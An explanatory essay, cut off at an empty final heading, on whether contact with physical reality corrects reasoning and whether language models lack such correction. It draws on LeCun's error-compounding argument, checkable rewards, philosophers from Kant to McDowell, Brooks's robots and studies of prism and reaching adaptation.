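# Whether contact with physical reality corrects reasoning, and whether AI systems lack that correction

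## What it means for reality to correct reasoning

The world doesn't depend on what people believe about it, so acting on a mistaken belief often exposes the mistake. A carpenter who overestimates how much a wall plug can hold puts up a shelf, loads it with books and later finds them on the floor. If a writer makes the same mistake and claims that the plug will hold forty kilograms in plasterboard, the error stands until a reader objects or tries it. Matthew Crawford, who left a think tank to open a motorcycle repair shop, drew much the same contrast in *Shop Class as Soulcraft*, published in The New Atlantis in 2006. He argued that craftsmen have to reckon with "the infallible judgment of reality" and that office workers mostly do not.

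Some philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers think that the contrast applies to AI. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and on their view it is in the writer's position permanently. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasoning left to itself accumulates error.
2. Perception and action expose people's errors, so that people can repair them.
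3. A model trained on text has nothing equivalent.
4. So its reasoning can go wrong without being stopped.

The three premises come from different sources. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of the first. His lecture slides, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), give a one-line formula for how error grows and conclude that models which write one piece of text after another are "doomed". He had not softened this view by April 2026, when Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which he treated language models as essentially a dead end and called for systems that learn from images, video and other real-world data. For the second premise, *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) argues that human reasoning in words rests on world models, which are internal models that predict what will happen. People acquire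 these models by interacting with things and with each other. On this account, current AI instead builds its knowledge of the world on language. The third premise appears in the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), which reports the view that models learn passively from text and so lack the feedback of experience.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises. The second premise says that perception and action expose errors, but it does not rule out other things that might do so. The third premise therefore has to claim that a model has no equivalent at all, and the lack of a body does not establish that. The argument also fits some kinds of reasoning better than others. Song and colleagues distinguish embodied reasoning, which depends on physical interaction and real-time feedback, from non-embodied reasoning, which includes everyday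 intuitive judgment as well as logic, mathematics and code. A human mathematician who drops a minus sign gets no physical feedback about the error either.

Two neighbouring disputes share much of this vocabulary. One is about whether a model's words have meaning. It descends from the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols inside a machine come to be about anything. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could still think about arithmetic, itself and even the structure of an outside world. He is explicit that he is asking which thoughts are possible, and that their justification is a separate matter. Correction of error belongs with justification, because a system could mean by "wall plug" exactly what a carpenter means and still be wrong about the load it can bear.

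The other dispute is about consciousness. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, observe that models interpret the word "heat" without feeling warmth. They may well be right about experience, but this matters for correction only if feeling helps to correct reasoning. Some correction doesn't depend on feeling, since a proof checker rejects a bad proof whether or not the prover feels anything.

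### How developers train and run a language model

Training starts with a large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. According to LeCun's slides, the text amounts to about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 450,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. He estimates that this is slightly less data, in bytes, than reaches a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years.

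That comparison is about quantity. What matters for correction is the standard that the training applies. Prediction training corrects the model constantly, at every token, but against what an author wrote next. If the source text has the plug holding forty kilograms, the model that predicts "forty" gets the credit, and the strength of the plug never enters into it. (Many authors had of course hung a shelf before they wrote about one, so some of the world's corrections reach the model second-hand.)

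Developers then train the model further. Some of this training uses human demonstrations and ratings, and Song and colleagues list it among the causes of biased reasoning because the raters have their own biases. Some of it is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. The reward can come from a person's opinion or from an automatic test of the result, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. A reward from an automatic test is a checkable reward, and it trains the model to produce results that pass the test rather than text that resembles its training data.

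In use, the model computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It works from a limited stretch of text, its context window. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that no separate state of mind persists from one token to the next, and that the model recovers from the text whatever it carries forward. Any mistake or correction in the context window is therefore part of the input for the next step. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so a correction is lost once its text leaves the window.

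Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and can go back over it. Developers also connect models to tools, such as a search engine, a program interpreter or a robot arm, whose results enter the context window as text or images. A model that uses tools in repeated steps and receives the result of each is called an agent. If an agent's program crashes, the agent receives the error message moments later, so describing it only as "trained on text" leaves out this feedback.

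### Three conditions for a working corrective

A corrective is anything that makes a reasoner's false beliefs or bad steps more likely to be found and fixed. The falling shelf is a corrective, and it works because it meets three conditions.

A badly built shelf will fall however confident the carpenter is in it. An outside check is a corrective that, like the falling shelf, does not depend on what the reasoner believes. Examples include an observation, a failed program test, and a rejected proof. Going over one's own calculation is also a corrective, and often a good one, but it is not an outside check, because the belief that caused a mistake may also cause one to miss it on review.

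The signal must also bear on the belief in question. The books on the floor show that at least one belief about the plug, the wall, the screw or the weight of the books was wrong, but not which one. Crawford talks of infallible judgment, but also describes old motorcycles whose symptoms fit so many causes that explicit analysis fails, and recommends having other mechanics around to test one's reasoning. In Crawford's history of the steam engine, mechanics who watched volume, pressure and temperature got the machine to work while theorists still thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and the running engine did not refute the theorists.

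Finally, the reasoner has to revise. A robotics experiment shows that a signal can arrive and change little. *Spotter* (2026) stopped robot-control models at the moment a grasp failed, told a second model, which handles images and text, about the failure, and asked it what to do differently. The robot then received the answer as a new instruction, for up to three further attempts. Across 320 failed grasps per setting, this did only slightly better than letting the robot try again from a fresh random start. The paper's explanation is that current robot models do not take in an instruction and change their behaviour as a language model does.

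*Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) found a failure that involves both the second and third conditions. The researchers gave models records of failed household tasks, including the goal, images, actions and feedback, and asked for a cause and a next step. The models changed their decisions when the cause was stated explicitly, but not when they only saw the same bad outcome repeated.

### Three channels

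"Contact with reality" covers at least three routes by which a signal can reach a person. One is perception, as when a carpenter sees a shelf sag. Perception needs no intervention, but it only covers what happens to be in view. Another is the consequences of action, as when the carpenter leans on the shelf to find out whether it holds. By acting, a person can choose what to test and answer questions that looking leaves open. Loading the shelf directly tests a belief about what would happen under load.

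The third route is the body's own condition, such as an aching shoulder, hunger or tiredness. Psychologists call sensing these states interoception. Kadambi and colleagues treat it as one half of embodiment (having a body that senses and acts in the physical world) and complain that AI research has focused almost entirely on the other half. According to *Shared worlds, shared minds*, interoception teaches an organism what matters to it. The strongest claim is Akila Kadambi's, in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, that the body serves as "a kind of built-in safety system" and that AI systems have no equivalent.

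Bodily signals don't fit the three conditions well. Hunger is independent of belief, but it reflects the state of the stomach and indicates almost nothing about the strength of a wall plug. Fatigue may make a person stop work, which limits the damage, but it doesn't show which step was wrong. Kadambi's list of what the body registers also includes uncertainty, which differs from hunger because how uncertain people feel depends largely on what they already believe. A carpenter who is confident but wrong about the plug feels no doubt to act on. Perception and action are better candidates for the second premise, and anyone who defends bodily signals has to show some other way that feelings lead to corrected beliefs.

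### What a check is worth

The first premise can be expressed mathematically. Suppose each step of a piece of reasoning is right with probability 0.98, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the result. The probability that fifty steps are all correct is then 0.98^50, or about 36%. LeCun's formula generalizes this. If e is the chance of an error at each token, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer.

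Suppose a check that never errs follows every tenth step, and any stretch of ten that fails it is redone. A stretch comes out right with probability 0.98^10, about 82%, so it takes 1/0.82, or about 1.22, attempts on average. Five stretches therefore take about 61 steps on average, compared with 50 in the unchecked run, and the chance of a correct result rises from 36% to 100%.

An imperfect check still helps a good deal. If it catches 80% of faulty stretches, then in any one attempt 82% of stretches are right and pass, just under 4% are wrong and pass, and the rest are sent back to be redone. About 96% of the accepted stretches are right, and the chance that all five are right is about 80%.

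*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the formula for unchecked reasoning. Small gains in step accuracy let a model reason for many more steps unaided, though never without limit. A model with step accuracy p reaches even odds of failure after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99%, and nearly 700 at 99.9%.

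All of this assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired, as Miranda (2026) sets out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes the systems people use, especially those with a checker attached. Relaxing only the last assumption is enough to keep errors from compounding without limit. If a reasoner errs with probability 2% at each step and, once off course, recovers with probability 20%, its chance of being on course settles near 91% however long the work goes on. A comment on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that models already make such repairs in their chains of thought, where they can write down a wrong answer and then revise it.

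Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions by giving models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, then naming one word per turn and asking for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without a chain of thought, even the best open model in that experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. This is worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because the formula assumes a constant error rate. But Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test, GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, carried out more than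 2,100 steps in a single turn with no outside check. The first premise is therefore too strong as a general law about reasoning without outside correction.

Independence can also fail between attempts at the same step, which makes the checked case worse. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps. A reasoner that fails at a hard step may well fail there again on the second try. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites similar evidence for whole tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs at the same task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independence would predict about 60%.

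Researchers still dispute how an AI agent's risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk is constant per unit of task length, as in radioactive decay. He abandoned that proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis suggested that the risk falls. Zhao shows that the curves behind both claims cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same apparent decline.

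In the worked example, the extreme case is a stretch that goes wrong in the same way every time. A perfect check never passes it, so the job stalls 64% of the time, but the reasoner knows something is wrong. The 80% check does worse. If it has an independent one-in-five chance of missing the fault on each attempt, a reasoner who keeps resubmitting the same faulty stretch will eventually get it through, and the chance of a correct result is back to 36%.

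## How philosophers and roboticists said the world checks thought, 1877 to 1994

A well-known image for the idea that thinking needs resistance comes from Immanuel Kant's introduction to the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A dove that feels the air resist its wings might suppose that it would fly better in empty space. It would actually fall, because the air that slows it down also holds it up. Kant thought Plato had made the same mistake when he left the world of the senses for a world of pure ideas, where he made no progress because he had nothing to push against.

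Kant argued that some questions, such as whether the world had a beginning, lie outside all possible experience, so anyone who answers them can be sure that experience will never contradict the answer. He thought that only an outright contradiction in their own reasoning would make people reconsider. Someone careful enough to stay consistent can avoid that and extend their theory indefinitely, but it is still a fabrication.

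Kant allowed one large exception, mathematics. Mathematicians get reliable results without consulting experience, and he thought this was because they can set their objects before the mind and inspect them, as a child does when adding five to seven on the fingers of one hand and seeing the twelve appear. So Kant did not expect all resistance to come through the senses. He also thought the success of mathematics had misled philosophers, who reasoned with the same confidence about subjects where they had nothing to inspect.

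### Peirce and the need for something outside opinion

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce based a theory of inquiry on the need for resistance. He held that doubt is an irritation people try to end, and that any firm belief ends it, whether true or false. He therefore began by comparing four ways of settling a belief to see which ones last.

The method of tenacity is to cling to a belief and avoid whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Tenacity fails because people keep meeting others who disagree and whose opinions seem as good as their own. Under the method of authority, a state or church teaches one doctrine and punishes those who reject it. That can last for centuries, until some people notice that other countries and ages believed differently, and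 that they themselves hold their creed only because of where they were born. The a priori method leaves people free to talk and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should be proportional to the lengths of strings that sound harmonious together, and Kepler at one time preferred a scheme based on the regular solids. Taste could not settle the matter, and Peirce thought metaphysics had swung back and forth for the same reason.

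In all three cases the belief depends on something about the believers. Peirce wanted beliefs to depend instead on "some external permanency", meaning something our thinking doesn't affect. It must also be able to affect everyone, so a private revelation doesn't qualify. Science works this way, and Peirce pointed out that it is the only one of the four methods that a person can apply wrongly. Tenacity has no standard beyond doing whatever seems necessary to keep the belief, whereas a scientific investigator can follow rules that seem sound and discover by further investigation that they are not. An outside check applies the same idea to a single belief.

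Peirce was less confident that people make good use of experience. He wrote that even strong intellects often go astray where experience does not continually check their results, like a ship at sea with no navigator aboard. He called experience a "corrective" to hope, but said that a lifetime of it does not usually cure people of expecting too much. He suspected that natural selection had made people logical about practical matters and had perhaps favoured pleasant illusions about everything else. If he was right, the second premise of the argument about AI, that perception and action expose people's errors, holds for only part of what people think about.

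In Peirce's account, other people's opinions undermine tenacity and authority. The free-trader in his example fears a protectionist's article rather than any fact about tariffs. A reasoner that received only sentences would also encounter opposing opinions, and the sentences would not change to suit its views. But Peirce wanted beliefs to depend on "nothing human", and human opinion shapes most of what people write. A library holds beliefs reached by all four of his methods, so where its books agree, the agreement may come from investigation, censorship or fashion.

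In lectures and drafts from around 1903, Peirce described what contact with reality is like. Someone who pushes a shoulder against a door that won't open feels effort and resistance together, and neither can occur without the other. He thought surprise was similar, because a person expects one thing and what happens forces a different thought on them. An expected event strengthens the habit of thought behind the expectation but teaches nothing new, whereas a surprising one makes the person look for a hypothesis to explain it. Peirce also noticed that people learn to provoke such clashes with reality when the clashes can do no harm. In *Actuality and Intelligibility*, Colapietro (2018) makes the point more strongly, saying that experience without the power to overthrow settled thinking is experience only in name. Peirce complained that Hegel "almost altogether ignores the Outward Clash", although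 Colapietro finds the two men closer than the complaint suggests.

### Quine and the problem of where to put the blame

When a shelf falls, the carpenter can't tell from the fall alone which belief was wrong. The American philosopher W. V. Quine based an account of knowledge on this problem in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). One of the dogmas is reductionism, the view that each meaningful statement can be translated into terms for immediate experience. If that were right, every statement would have its own test. Quine argued that experience tests statements about the world only as a group. He pictured knowledge as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with the fabric, people have to revise some statement, but logic doesn't determine which one. They can keep any statement if they change enough others, and any statement can be revised, even a law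 of logic. Quine thought that in practice people try to disturb the whole as little as possible.

Astronomers faced this choice twice in the nineteenth century. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had calculated. When Mercury's orbit also turned out to be slightly off, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the sun. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy. A planet out of place was a sign of an unknown planet in the first case and of a faulty theory in the second.

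What people conclude from the fallen shelf depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the carpenter is 90% sure that the plug can take the load and 60% sure that the wall is sound. Suppose also that the two beliefs are independent, and that the shelf falls if either is false and stays up otherwise. The fall rules out the case in which both are true, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The remaining 0.46 divides into 0.36 for a good plug in a bad wall, 0.06 for a bad plug in a good wall, and 0.04 for a bad plug in a bad wall. The carpenter should now be 0.36/0.46, or about 78%, sure of the plug and only 0.06/0.46, or about 13%, sure of the wall. A second carpenter who started with the two figures reversed would blame the plug for the same fall. They could settle the disagreement by putting the same kind of plug into a wall that they both trust.

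Quine's picture is awkward for a reasoner that receives only sentences, because reports of observations reach it as more sentences. Suppose it reads on a thousand pages that the plug holds forty kilograms, and on one that the shelf fell. The smallest change to its beliefs is to treat the report of the fall as a mistake, and often that would be sensible. The carpenter has less freedom, because he can blame the wall but can't very well decide that the shelf is still up.

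### Coherentism and the isolation objection

If beliefs meet experience as a body, one might go further and hold, as coherentists do, that beliefs are justified only by how well they fit together. Coherentism is an answer to the regress problem. A person defends one belief by citing a second, and the second by citing a third, and it seems the chain must go on forever, circle back or stop at something with no support. Foundationalists hold that it stops at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as beliefs about one's present experience. Most coherentists reject the picture of a chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains their alternative with Otto Neurath's image of a ship at sea, in which no part is the foundation for the rest and the crew keep the ship seaworthy by replacing defective parts.

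Laurence BonJour set out one of the fullest versions of coherentism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He held that a coherent system of beliefs must be consistent, both logically and in the probabilities it assigns. Its beliefs should also have many strong inferential links and few unexplained anomalies, and should not fall into unrelated clusters.

Checking for these things does expose errors, so coherence is one way to correct beliefs. But even logical consistency is hard to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* reports Christopher Cherniak's calculation for testing 138 beliefs with a truth table, which has one line for every combination of true and false. If checking each line took only as long as light takes to cross a proton, the whole table would still take more than twenty billion years. Quicker methods work for many sets of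 beliefs, but nobody applies them to everything they believe.

BonJour also clearly stated what became known as the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and yet "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man climbing a mountain, whose beliefs fit together and fit what he sees. If his beliefs froze and he were taken to an opera house during a performance of *La Bohème*, he would still believe he was on the mountain. His beliefs would cohere as well as before, but those about his surroundings would be false.

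A related objection is that for any coherent system, there are equally coherent systems that contradict it. Suppose a ship leaves port at latitude 40° north and steers due west by compass for ten days at six knots, covering 1,440 nautical miles, and the air grows warmer along the way. In the navigator's account, the compass was accurate, so the ship is still at 40° and the air is warmer because the weather has been fine. In the mate's account, the compass was five degrees out and the ship has been heading slightly south of west. That would put it 1,440 × sin 5°, or about 125 nautical miles, further south. A degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles, so the ship would now be at about 38°, and the air would be warmer because it is nearer the tropics. Both accounts are consistent, fit every entry in the log and explain the warmer air, so rereading the log cannot show which is right.

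Then the clouds clear, and a sailor measures the Pole Star at 38° above the horizon. The star's height roughly equals the observer's latitude, so the reading rules out the navigator's account if the sextant works. Quine's point still applies, because the navigator can make the account coherent again by adding that the sextant reads two degrees low. A reading from a second sextant could then refute the new account.

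Suppose a passenger locked in a cabin can follow this dispute only through notes pushed under the door. If someone looked at the Pole Star and wrote down its height as 38°, that note does as much to settle the dispute as looking would. If the writer instead copied the latitude from the navigator's chart, the note would give 40° and add no evidence, though it might look just as authoritative. A sentence can therefore pass on the result of an outside check, but the passenger has to work out, mostly from other notes, which ones report what someone saw on deck.

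### What experience contributes, according to BonJour, Davidson and McDowell

BonJour tried to answer the isolation objection without giving up coherentism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he started from "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which come to a person without inference or choice, as when someone glances at a shelf and finds themselves believing that it sags. His Observation Requirement states that a system can contain justified beliefs about the world only if it includes the belief that a reasonable variety of these spontaneous beliefs are likely to be true. If the beliefs of the man in the opera house were no longer frozen, he would soon start to believe that he could hear singing, and he would have to reconcile that with his other beliefs. BonJour argued that a system which stays coherent for a long time while taking in such beliefs probably does so because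 it is roughly right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers attempts of this kind unpromising, because the larger the role a theory gives experience, the more it resembles foundationalism. It suggests instead that coherentists count experiences, as well as beliefs, among the things that must cohere. BonJour himself abandoned coherentism in 1999.

A reasoner that receives only sentences could meet the Observation Requirement, at least in form, because it does not choose which sentences arrive and may believe that certain sources are usually right. But that belief can be false and still satisfy the requirement. The passenger who trusts a forger's notes could meet it too, since the notes provide new input every day that the passenger did not choose.

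In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Donald Davidson claimed that only a belief can count as a reason for another belief. In his view, a sensation can cause someone to believe that it is raining, but it is not a claim about anything, so it cannot support or contradict a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is implausible. When it appears to someone that it is raining, the content of that appearance is that it is raining. People also cite experience as a reason, for example when they are asked why they think their leg hurts and answer that they can feel it.

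Davidson had a separate answer to the worry about isolation. To work out what a speaker means by "rain", an interpreter has to look at what usually prompts the speaker to use the word. An interpreter who took most of the speaker's beliefs about their surroundings to be false would have no basis for saying what those beliefs were. Davidson concluded that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Even if the argument works, it helps little with correction, because it gives no way to tell which beliefs are false. The carpenter could be right about walls, books and gravity but wrong about which plug will hold the shelf, and the argument wouldn't identify the mistake.

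On Davidson's view, human senses and incoming sentences play the same role, which is to cause new beliefs. These may conflict with old ones, and the reasoner resolves any conflict by looking for the best overall fit. But a person at a window usually comes to believe that it is raining because of rain, and stops believing it when the rain stops. A reasoner that has only text comes to believe it because somebody wrote it, and the text stays the same when the weather changes.

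John McDowell thought that Davidson had left too little contact between thought and the world. In *Mind and World* (1994) he compared a system of beliefs constrained only by other beliefs to a wheel spinning without friction, an image similar to Kant's dove. He argued that if experience merely causes beliefs, it excuses people for holding them, as a blow to the head might, but gives them no reason to. He also rejected the older idea that raw sensation, before any concepts apply to it, can be a foundation for beliefs. A bare patch of colour gives no more support to the belief that a shelf is sagging than to countless other beliefs.

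McDowell's own answer was that perception already involves concepts. A person looking at the shelf sees that it is sagging, and because this has the form of something one could believe, it can be a reason for believing it. The person does not decide what to see, and need not accept it. His example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. The appearance, though wrong in this case, is therefore partly independent of what the person believes, as an outside check must be.

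A reasoner that receives only sentences has plenty of material in the right form to serve as reasons. But if McDowell is right, it never takes in a fact itself, only somebody's word for it. This matters for correction mainly because a person who doubts a first look can look again from closer up or from another angle, while a reader can only consult more text. The distinction is harder to draw if some of the sentences come from instruments, because a thermometer wired to a printer produces text that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the temperature, and a reader can ask for another reading.

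G. K. Chesterton and Hannah Arendt described reasoning that stays valid after it has lost contact with experience. In *Orthodoxy* (1908), Chesterton wrote that a madman is someone who has lost everything except his reason. A man who believes that everyone is conspiring against him can easily explain their denials, since conspirators would deny it. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) and the essay *Ideology and Terror* (1953), Arendt found the same pattern in politics. In her account, ideological thinkers deduce the whole course of history from a single premise, such as a struggle between races, and treat contrary experience as irrelevant. She thought lonely people were especially open to this because they no longer had others with whom to compare what they had seen. Chesterton's madman is a literary type and Arendt's evidence is historical, so neither can show how common the condition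 is. But both described people who could still see and hear, yet didn't revise their beliefs in response.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to the subject because robots kept getting lost. Early mobile robots generally repeated a cycle of sensing their surroundings, building an internal model of them, planning a route on the model and following it. If the model was wrong, or if something moved after the robot had built it, the plan was wrong too. Shakey, which researchers at SRI in California built in the late 1960s, coped with this partly because they had given its rooms plain walls and large painted blocks. Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart, which Brooks knew from his student days, moved about a metre at a time and stopped for ten to fifteen minutes to compute. On an outdoor run, the shadows it was using as landmarks moved noticeably as the hours passed, and it misjudged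 its own position.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long criticised AI for relying on internal models, and in 1990 Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. Brooks's objection was more practical. He argued that a stored map goes out of date, so a robot that needs to know where a chair is should keep looking at it. Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, quote his principle that "the world is its own best model" as the basis of behaviour-based robotics.

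Brooks published the design in 1986 as the subsumption architecture. It consists of layers of simple controllers, all running at once. Each layer has its own connection to the sensors, and engineers get one layer working on a real robot before they add the next. On Allen, the first of these robots, the bottom layer only avoided collisions. It treated every object the sonar detected as a force pushing the robot away, with nearer objects exerting more force, and added up the forces to get a direction to move. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away.

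The second layer made the robot wander. About every ten seconds it picked a new heading at random. It combined this heading with the pushes from nearby objects, and the result replaced the bottom layer's output. Engineers did not have to rewrite the bottom layer to add the second, and the robot still avoided collisions when the wandering layer produced no output.

The third layer used sonar to look for distant places and steered the robot toward them. It replaced the random heading with its own, but the collision avoidance underneath could still change that heading. If someone stepped in the way, the robot swerved without first updating a map. The third layer received no message about the swerve. It measured how far the wheels had turned, detected that the robot was off course, and issued a new heading.

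Later robots did more with the same method. Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat. Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand had closed on something. If a person handed Herbert a can, it would therefore carry on as though it had found the can itself. A robot following a stored plan would have needed to detect that the plan no longer applied.

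These robots are good evidence that frequent sensing can keep movement on course with very little computation. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, because Brooks reduced the problem of false beliefs largely by building machines with few beliefs. Herbert, for example, was never wrong about which desk had a can on it because it held no beliefs about that.

This is also the main reason the method did not reach abstract reasoning. A robot can learn about a chair in the room by sensing it, but it cannot learn this way about a chair in another building, a shelf that nobody has built yet or the validity of a proof. David Kirsh made this objection in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), arguing that much of what people do depends on thinking about absent things, which requires concepts and internal representations. Work in Brooks's own laboratory also supported his argument. Maja Matarić's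 robot Toto had to find its way back to places it could no longer sense, so it stored landmarks, though as small active controllers rather than as a map that a separate planner read.

The layers also posed an engineering problem, because people designed them by hand and each new one could interfere with those below it. Brooks acknowledged in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) that he did not know how many layers anyone could add before the interactions became unmanageable. Evolution gave him reason for hope. Simple animals took an immense time to evolve perception and movement, while reasoning and language appeared very late, so he inferred that reasoning must be fairly easy once a creature can perceive and move around. AI has since developed in closer to the opposite order, with programs that write essays and proofs arriving before robots that can tidy an unfamiliar room.

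The experiment by Spinelli and Martins shows both approaches. They had GPT-5.1, a model trained on text and images, steer a small wheeled robot towards a toy penguin. After every movement, the model received a new camera image, all the earlier images and its own written reasoning. In one run, the robot drove forward until the penguin was out of view. The model inferred that the penguin was now to the left and turned to find it, which a purely reactive controller could not have done. Later in the same run, the model lost the penguin again and headed for a different one in the background. The robot failed to touch the toy in one of five attempts, when it caught on a table leg that it had no sensor to feel.

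## When perception and feedback correct people, and when they fail to

A robot with few beliefs can simply respond to its latest sensor reading. People bring expectations to what they see, and when an observation conflicts with an expectation, either could be wrong. For quantities such as distance or weight, a standard formula from statistics gives the size of the correction:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

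The difference in brackets is the prediction error. K is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the error to act on:

K = prior variance / (prior variance + sensory variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far off an estimate typically is. The prior variance is the variance of the old estimate, and the sensory variance is the variance of the new observation.

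Suppose a walker believes that a gate is 10 m away, with a standard deviation of 3 m, and then sees it at 6 m. On a clear day, sight might have a standard deviation of 1 m. K, the weight given to sight, is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and the estimate moves to 6.4 m. In fog, the same sighting might have a standard deviation of 9 m, so K is 9/(9 + 81), or 0.1, and the estimate moves only to 9.6 m.

K can also be small without fog. A walker who is sure of the 10 m to within 0.3 m has a K of about 0.08 and ends up at about 9.7 m. A walker who sees perfectly but wrongly thinks their glasses are faulty, and discounts what they see accordingly, also ends up at about 9.7 m. The effect of an outside check can therefore depend heavily on how sure someone was beforehand.

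Weak evidence can add up. If their errors are independent, 81 foggy looks that average 6 m provide as much evidence as one clear look. But if the fog distorts every look in the same direction, more looks only make the walker more confident in the wrong distance. Revealing the mistake would take a different kind of evidence, such as pacing out the distance.

### Correcting a reach

Körding and Wolpert, in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), tested whether people weigh evidence in this way. Ten people reached for a target with a finger they could not see, while a cursor represented it. The computer displaced the cursor sideways by an amount that changed on every trial, averaging 1 cm to the right with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, the computer flashed a sharp, blurred or very blurred cursor for a tenth of a second, or showed nothing.

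After a thousand practice trials, people who saw nothing pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target, so they had learned the average displacement almost exactly. When they saw the cursor, they combined it with that average. The researchers' estimates of sensory uncertainty correspond to a K of about 0.66 for the sharp cursor, 0.36 for the blurred cursor and 0.28 for the very blurred cursor. If the true displacement was 2 cm, people would on average have corrected for 1.66, 1.36 and 1.28 cm respectively.

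This doesn't show that people use the best possible K, because the researchers estimated the uncertainty of people's vision from the same pointing errors, and they claim only a qualitative match. *Individual Differences in Motor Noise and Adaptation Rate Are Optimally Related* reports a correlation of 0.54, across 69 people, between how fast each person adapted and the K that the formula predicts from the variability of their movements. The formula describes averages better than single movements. *How Does Our Motor System Determine Its Learning Rate?* (van Beers, 2012) tested whether people choose the best rate of correction for each movement, and the results did not fit.

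A strong expectation can also make people ignore good evidence for a long time. In Körding and Wolpert's *Probabilistic Inference in Human Sensorimotor Processing*, six people faced a harder version in which the cursor usually jumped far to the left or right. At first they disregarded the feedback and behaved as though their hand would appear where they felt it to be. Over 4,000 trials, their average error fell from 1.97 cm to 0.84 cm.

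Prism goggles produce a larger and steadier error by bending light so that everything appears to one side of its true position. An 18-dioptre prism shifts the apparent position of an object a metre away by about 18 cm. In *The effects of prior exposure to prism lenses* (2023), people wearing lenses of about this strength pointed at a target 60 times. At first they missed widely in the direction of the shift, but their errors then fell to the level they had shown without prisms.

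When people take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction, which shows that the practice changed how they aim. *Prism adaptation does not alter configural processing of faces* found that at least three quarters of this aftereffect remained after an unrelated task with faces. The adjustment that had corrected their aim now caused errors, and they would need more feedback to remove it.

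Even a short delay in feedback can weaken its effect on movement. Kitazawa, Kohno and Uka (1995), in *Effects of delayed visual information*, blocked people's view while they pointed and let them see where the finger had landed either immediately or after a delay of up to ten seconds. A delay of 50 milliseconds reduced the speed and the amount of adaptation by 30 to 40%. People can correct their beliefs after much longer delays. For example, someone can learn from a letter that arrives a week late.

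Adaptation also requires a working mechanism for using the feedback. Martin, Keating and colleagues (1996), in *Throwing while looking through prisms*, asked people to throw balls of clay at a target. Healthy people adapted within a series of throws, but damage to the cerebellum and the pathway that feeds it impaired adaptation. These patients could see the clay land in the wrong place, and that feedback was independent of their beliefs and bore directly on their aim, but their aim did not change as it should have.

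### Barenholtz's objection

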